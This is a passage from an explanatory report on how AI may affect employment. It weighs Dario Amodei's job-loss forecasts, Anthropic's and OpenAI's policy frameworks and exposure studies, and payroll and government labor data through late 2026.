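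The evidence for this is thin. AI learned to read X-rays better than radiologists while hospitals still needed people to move beds, so it does not always reach the least educated workers first. Within a profession, people at the lowest level are also mostly new rather than less able. They would normally improve with practice, but there may be nobody willing to pay them while they get it. In 2024, Amodei himself suggested that AI might "level the playing field between humans" in some ways. Both views could be true at different times if AI first helps weaker workers catch up and then overtakes them.

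Amodei's last reason for doubt is that AI companies quickly fix their models' weaknesses. If a machine makes widgets but people must still load the raw material, and loading was 1 percent of the work, workers can load a hundred times as much and keep their jobs. Gaps in AI's abilities may not last long enough for workers to make that shift. Developers collect examples of tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them. For example, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this limitation was permanent.

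Training models on their mistakes can reduce the 10 percent of work that was supposed to keep everyone employed, but only where that work needs people because models make mistakes that developers can measure. A court may instead require a human lawyer, or a client may want a person to hold responsible, and more training data won't change either requirement.

### His replies to economists' objections

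Amodei accepts that many businesses will adopt AI slowly, so he allowed up to five years for the disruption of entry-level jobs, although he expects AI that could do most or all jobs much sooner. But he thinks slow adoption would "merely buy us time". He expects new companies to help older ones adopt AI or, failing that, to take their customers while employing far fewer people. He worries that wealth could then concentrate in Silicon Valley.

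Others expect people to move into physical work. Amodei replies that machines already do much of it, and that powerful AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them. He adds that even if AI displaced only office workers, the disruption would be larger and faster than any before it. He was more optimistic about physical work in 2024, when he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world for "a significant time".

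Amodei is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch. He says many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, and that his sister found Claude, Anthropic's AI, more supportive than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. Altman concluded the opposite from how people reacted to an AI answering his messages. Neither anecdote proves much, but Amodei also makes the better argument that a taste for human contact would have to provide work for nearly the whole labor force.

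His objection to comparative advantage is that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile. In the earlier example, a person gains at most nine reports an hour by trading a consultation instead of writing a report. If finding the client, checking the work and handling the payment use up more than nine reports an hour, the trade is no longer worthwhile.

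Whether this matters depends on the price of computing. When computing rents for $2,000 an hour, nine reports are worth $18, which would pay for a fair amount of administration. At $20 an hour they are worth 18 cents, and almost any human paperwork would cost more. But AI could do the paperwork too, and then the cost of arranging a trade would fall along with the price of computing. Amodei's other objection, the wage ceiling again, is harder to answer. Even if arranging trades cost nothing, people might still have something to offer only at very low wages.

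### When he expects powerful AI

Much of this depends on when AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI already does some of what he lists, such as proving unsolved theorems.

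In January 2026 Amodei gave this a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. In June he wrote that it was likely if AI kept following the scaling laws, improving predictably with more computing and training, for another year or two.

If powerful AI takes several decades to arrive, today's children can choose careers with it in mind, as many farmers' children chose other work. If it arrives within a few years, as Amodei expects, people who already have jobs will bear most of the disruption.

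### Jevons in May, "enduring job loss" in June

On May 5, 2026, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei used the Jevons paradox to explain how jobs might survive. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, the other 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. Like the formula above, it implies that a process that is 90 percent automated can run at most ten times as fast.

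Amodei had made the same argument, with the same percentages, in 2024, but the emphasis was new. Lichtenberg presents it as a new story and wonders whether evidence changed Amodei's mind or whether the old story had become politically damaging. Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon at the time. Amodei qualified the new emphasis almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain may suffer a "big disruption".

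Dimon was more confident than Amodei that capitalism would create new jobs, and said life generally gets better, though "not always if that town loses a factory". Both supported government-funded retraining and some support for displaced workers' wages. Dimon cited the help given to workers after the North American Free Trade Agreement as a model, but admitted that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

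A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) put the long-term risk more strongly. He wrote that there is "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI replicates human cognition so broadly. In a footnote, however, he says the *pace* of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. That argument is weaker, because he had conceded in January that speed alone doesn't prevent recovery.

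Amodei also says that he doesn't want this outcome and warns about it so that governments and companies can prepare. He says Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with the staff they have instead of cutting jobs. In January he suggested that rich companies might one day pay employees long after they stopped being useful in the traditional sense. That wouldn't help someone whose employer had gone bankrupt competing with those companies.

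### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States alongside Amodei's June essay. The company sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent, with workers changing jobs quickly | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, job matching, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
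| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for the worst-hit industries, payments for people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use, possibly a basic income or a national AI fund, public jobs in work such as care |

Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Anthropic cites US evidence that it gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Anthropic says traditional government retraining has a mixed record. Short courses linked to particular employers have done better, and job recommendation systems have had modest effects.

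All of these measures assume that there are suitable jobs to move to, and Anthropic acknowledges that there may not be. It writes that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor across most of the economy, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium". Some of the early measures could do harm in that case, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job.

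The unemployment rate is also an imperfect trigger. It counts only people who are looking for work, so it would have missed many of the farm workers who gave up looking when tractors came. It would also miss an accountant who now earns half as much in a warehouse. Anthropic recognizes the problem and wants governments to also watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but it doesn't say what level of any of these should prompt action.

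Anthropic gives no unemployment figure for the top tier either. Economists usually put US unemployment at about 25 percent in 1933, so even the 20 percent in Amodei's 2025 warning would fall short of it. Anthropic is least certain about this tier and does not yet endorse specific policies for it. It designed the framework for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. In the same month, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be a year or two away.

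Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company announcement with the same title as Amodei's essay, adds $350 million in funding, with $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program.

### The end of 2026

The early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year range passed in May 2026. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. That doesn't refute the forecast, which runs until May 2030.

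Amodei has not withdrawn his 2025 warning. On November 25, Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that he thought AI might replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years. The deadline has moved to late 2031 if he was counting from November, but is unchanged if he was repeating the 2025 warning.

By then he was also talking about slowing AI down. In September he called its exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports that in December he said employment risks could limit how fast the United States deploys AI, and that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone. According to Betz's *Anthropic CEO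 backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), he would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

The remark about employment could be a prediction that fear of job losses will hold AI back, or a recommendation that this fear should hold it back. Anthropic's framework supports the second reading, at least once unemployment reaches about 10 percent. At that point the company would back regulations and incentives to slow displacement if they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

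## What do the companies' own studies and the employment data show?

The data so far show employers hiring fewer young people into some of the office jobs that AI can partly do, but no clear rise in unemployment among people who already had those jobs. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and parts of it are awkward for both Altman and Amodei.

### What "exposed to AI" means

Much of this research relies on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *GPTs are GPTs* estimates how much of each occupation a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up. It uses 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, a US database of what workers do. It counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes and whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

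Raters gave each task one of three labels. "No exposure" meant that AI couldn't halve the time the task took at equal quality. "Direct exposure" meant that a language model could do so by itself, and the third label meant that it could do so only with extra software built around it. The authors and people who had reviewed AI outputs for OpenAI produced one set of ratings, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced another. The two sets agreed on whether a task was exposed at all for about 82 percent of tasks, but on the exact label for only 66 percent.

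Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three scores. Suppose a language model alone could halve the time an insurance clerk spends on two of ten equally important tasks, and added software could do so for four more.

| Score | What it counts | The clerk's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | Direct exposure only | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| β (beta) | Direct exposure, plus half of the exposure through software | (2 + ½ × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
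| ζ (zeta) | Both kinds in full | (2 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6 |

The study's best-known results, which use the middle score, are that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19 percent figure falls to 3 percent if only direct exposure counts and rises to 49 percent if exposure through all the possible software counts too.

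Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. O*NET sorts occupations into five levels by how much preparation they require. The share of workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed was zero at the lowest level, 34.5 percent at the fourth, and 26 percent at the fifth. Exposure was high in jobs that depend on writing and programming and low in jobs that depend on science and critical thinking.

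Exposure scores don't show whether anyone loses a job, or where dismissed workers would go next. If the clerk's ten tasks take equal time and AI halves the time needed for six of them, seven clerks can do the work of ten. The employer might dismiss three clerks, or might keep all ten because lower prices bring in more customers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied the years 2010 to 2023 and found that employers' demand for labor fell in tasks more exposed to AI. But demand fell less in occupations where AI affected only a few tasks, because workers could put more effort into the others.

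The ratings are also dated, though many later studies still use them. They record what people familiar with AI in early 2023 thought it could do, and the raters often knew little about the occupations. The method even gives barbers fairly high exposure, because it doesn't weigh how important each task is to the job.

### OpenAI's four paths

In April 2026 OpenAI tried to assess how exposure to AI might affect jobs. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, using three questions. Can AI do a meaningful share of the tasks? Must a person still deliver, supervise or answer for the work? If the work became cheaper, would people buy enough more of it to use up the time saved?

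The answers put each occupation on one of four paths. The example jobs below come from OpenAI's summary, and the unemployment rates are for the first quarters of 2024 and 2026.

| Path | Share of jobs | Examples | Task time exposed | Unemployment, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 90% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganize | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 67% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
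| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, mental-health counselors, financial advisers | 72% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, roofers, many food-service workers | 27% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The jobs that could grow are slightly more exposed to AI than the jobs likely to reorganize, where Richmond thinks employment may fall. Ranking the two groups by exposure alone would wrongly put the jobs that could grow at greater risk. Exposure would also be a misleading guide to the risk for court reporters. They are among the most exposed workers on some measures, but in most jurisdictions the law still requires a person to certify the transcript.

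The framework's weakest part is its estimates of demand, which come from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Researchers asked the model how much more people would buy over two to three years if an occupation's output became 10 percent cheaper. The estimate for teachers was 3 to 4.5 percent more, while graphic designers and software developers were among the occupations with the largest estimated increases. Richmond notes that the estimates largely match published research where a comparison is possible, but GPT-5.4 may have learned them from that research.

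The categories are also hard to apply consistently. By Richmond's definitions, software developers should be among the jobs that could grow, since demand for their work responds so strongly to price, but OpenAI's summary lists them as likely to reorganize. The framework accounts for the human side of care and teaching but leaves out a broader preference for dealing with people, such as customers' reluctance to talk to a machine. In May, Altman gave that preference as the reason he had been wrong about office jobs.

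Unemployment rose most in the jobs least exposed to AI, so AI was evidently not the main cause. One reason may be that people don't yet use AI for most of what it could do. In the occupations at higher risk, 90 percent of task time was exposed, but ChatGPT use accounted for only about 24 percent. The ChatGPT figure covers consumer accounts in late 2025, so it excludes AI that companies build into their own systems.

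OpenAI stresses that the 18 percent is not a forecast of job losses. The framework also doesn't track individual workers, so it puts a telemarketer and a proofreader in the same category even if one could easily find similar work and the other couldn't.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory tested more directly whether exposed workers were losing their jobs. They replaced possible exposure with what they call observed exposure, which counts a task only if language models could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it largely by itself and half weight if Claude assists a person. Language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the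 highest coverage, at 75 percent.

They used the government's monthly household survey to compare the quarter of workers with the most observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates hardly changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would have picked up a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, with unemployment among exposed workers doubling from 3 to 6 percent, but not a much smaller effect.

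It would also miss some of the harm Amodei worries about. The survey classifies employed people by their current job, so a financial analyst who loses her job and starts driving a delivery van counts as an employed driver, even if she earns much less. If enough former analysts become drivers and other drivers lose work, unemployment rises in the unexposed group, and AI appears to have harmed analysts less than it did.

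McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data in July 2026 and, according to Lichtenberg, again found that unemployment had not risen for exposed workers relative to others. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

One of McCrory's reasons is that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any O*NET occupation. That is limited reassurance, because the employer in the insurance example could manage with seven clerks instead of ten even though AI couldn't speed up four of their ten tasks. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), which summarizes his essay, includes a better argument. People who have used Claude for six months get better results from it, which would be surprising if it could do the work without them. But this argument is about the AI of mid-2026, and Amodei's forecast is about later AI.

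### Fewer first jobs

The evidence of harm is stronger for people just starting out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

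Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The exposed occupations employed 19 percent fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with other occupations. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent over the whole period.

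The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Most of the gap is therefore not displacement in the strict sense, because the young people affected never had those jobs.

Farming shrank in a similar way, and young people adapted well. But a graduate looking for a first job today may already have spent years training for an exposed occupation. Growth in less exposed jobs suggests that some young people have found other work, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms still fell by about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew.

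Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall in young people's employment. The best evidence that it did is that the shortfall appears mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, not where they use it as an assistant. The shortfall remains when technology firms and computing jobs are excluded, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

Differences in education between occupations make the result less certain. In a set of firms that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points, and is barely statistically significant, when the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and they can't rule out zero.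 Graduate jobs may have become scarcer for reasons other than AI, but AI is also most useful in those jobs, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations also fluctuated before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. It is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The ADP firms are bigger than average and all survived the whole period.

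Massenkoff and McCrory found something similar in different data. In the household survey, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in the most exposed occupations was on average 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. Workers over 25 had no such drop. The result is only just statistically significant, and young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found different ones or gone back to school.

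Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The brief says AI may be partly responsible.

### Do companies that buy AI hire more?

A study published in June 2026 seems to support Altman's remark that the heaviest users of AI are hiring the most. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) studied 21,559 US firms that use Ramp, which provides company cards and payments. They could see when each firm began paying for AI, and they took its headcount from Revelio Labs, which collects online career profiles. All three authors work for either Ramp or Revelio Labs.

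They grouped the firms that bought AI by spending per employee and compared each group with firms that would later spend similar amounts but hadn't started yet. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the third of firms that spent the most was on average 10.2 percent higher than the comparison implied, and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. The lighter spenders had no significant change in headcount.

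Firms that are already growing may buy more AI. The typical heavy spender was growing by 8.9 percent a year before it adopted AI, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never adopted it. A start-up that has just raised money may hire people and subscribe to AI tools in the same few months, which makes it seem that the AI caused the hiring. Comparing firms with those that bought AI later reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 3 of the 11 months before adoption that the researchers checked, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from the comparison firms'.

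The heavy spenders are small, with about 27 employees each. They employed roughly 44,000 people in total, while the lighter spenders employed about 770,000. Even if AI caused the growth, it happened at firms with about 5 percent of the workers at companies that bought AI. The growth doesn't contradict the ADP study, because small technology firms can hire beginners while large employers hire fewer of them.

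### Amodei's forecast and Altman's change of mind

The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), puts US unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over that year while the labor force shrank by about 1 million, so roughly as many people had jobs as the year before. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000.

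These figures could miss displaced workers who have given up looking for work, but there is little sign of that. The number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, though a single month's change is weak evidence. About 28 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, but these figures don't separate people who lost work to AI from everyone else.

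Whether displaced workers find comparable jobs is harder to tell. The Anthropic, ADP and Ramp studies don't follow people from a job lost to AI into the next one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that exposure to AI has affected the number of jobs more than base pay, but their pay figures cover people who hold the exposed jobs, not those who lost them and moved to other kinds of work.

Unemployment would have to rise by six points, to 10 percent, by May 2030 to reach even the low end of Amodei's 2025 forecast. It rose by about five points in the 2007–2009 recession, so this is possible, but it would take far more than a hiring slowdown among the young. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent.

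The young workers' shortfall in the ADP data grew by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent in May 2030, which would be severe but still less than the 50 percent of entry-level office jobs in Amodei's forecast. AI may account for only part of the shortfall. But Amodei doesn't expect a steady pace, because he expects AI to improve until it can do whole jobs. Data about the AI that firms use today can't rule that out.

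Executives expect a much smaller change. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that US executives think AI will reduce headcount at their own firms by 1.2 percent over three years. Executives know their own plans well, but they may not foresee new competitors with far fewer employees. Amodei thinks such competitors could cause much of the disruption.

Altman had good reason to say in May that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. But the evidence of harm is strongest for those jobs, so his relief may have been premature. His July claim that AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed has less support. 华尔街见闻 reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had eliminated about 16,000 more jobs a month than it created over the previous year, a net loss of about 190,000 jobs. That is small compared with the 6.9 million people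 who are unemployed.
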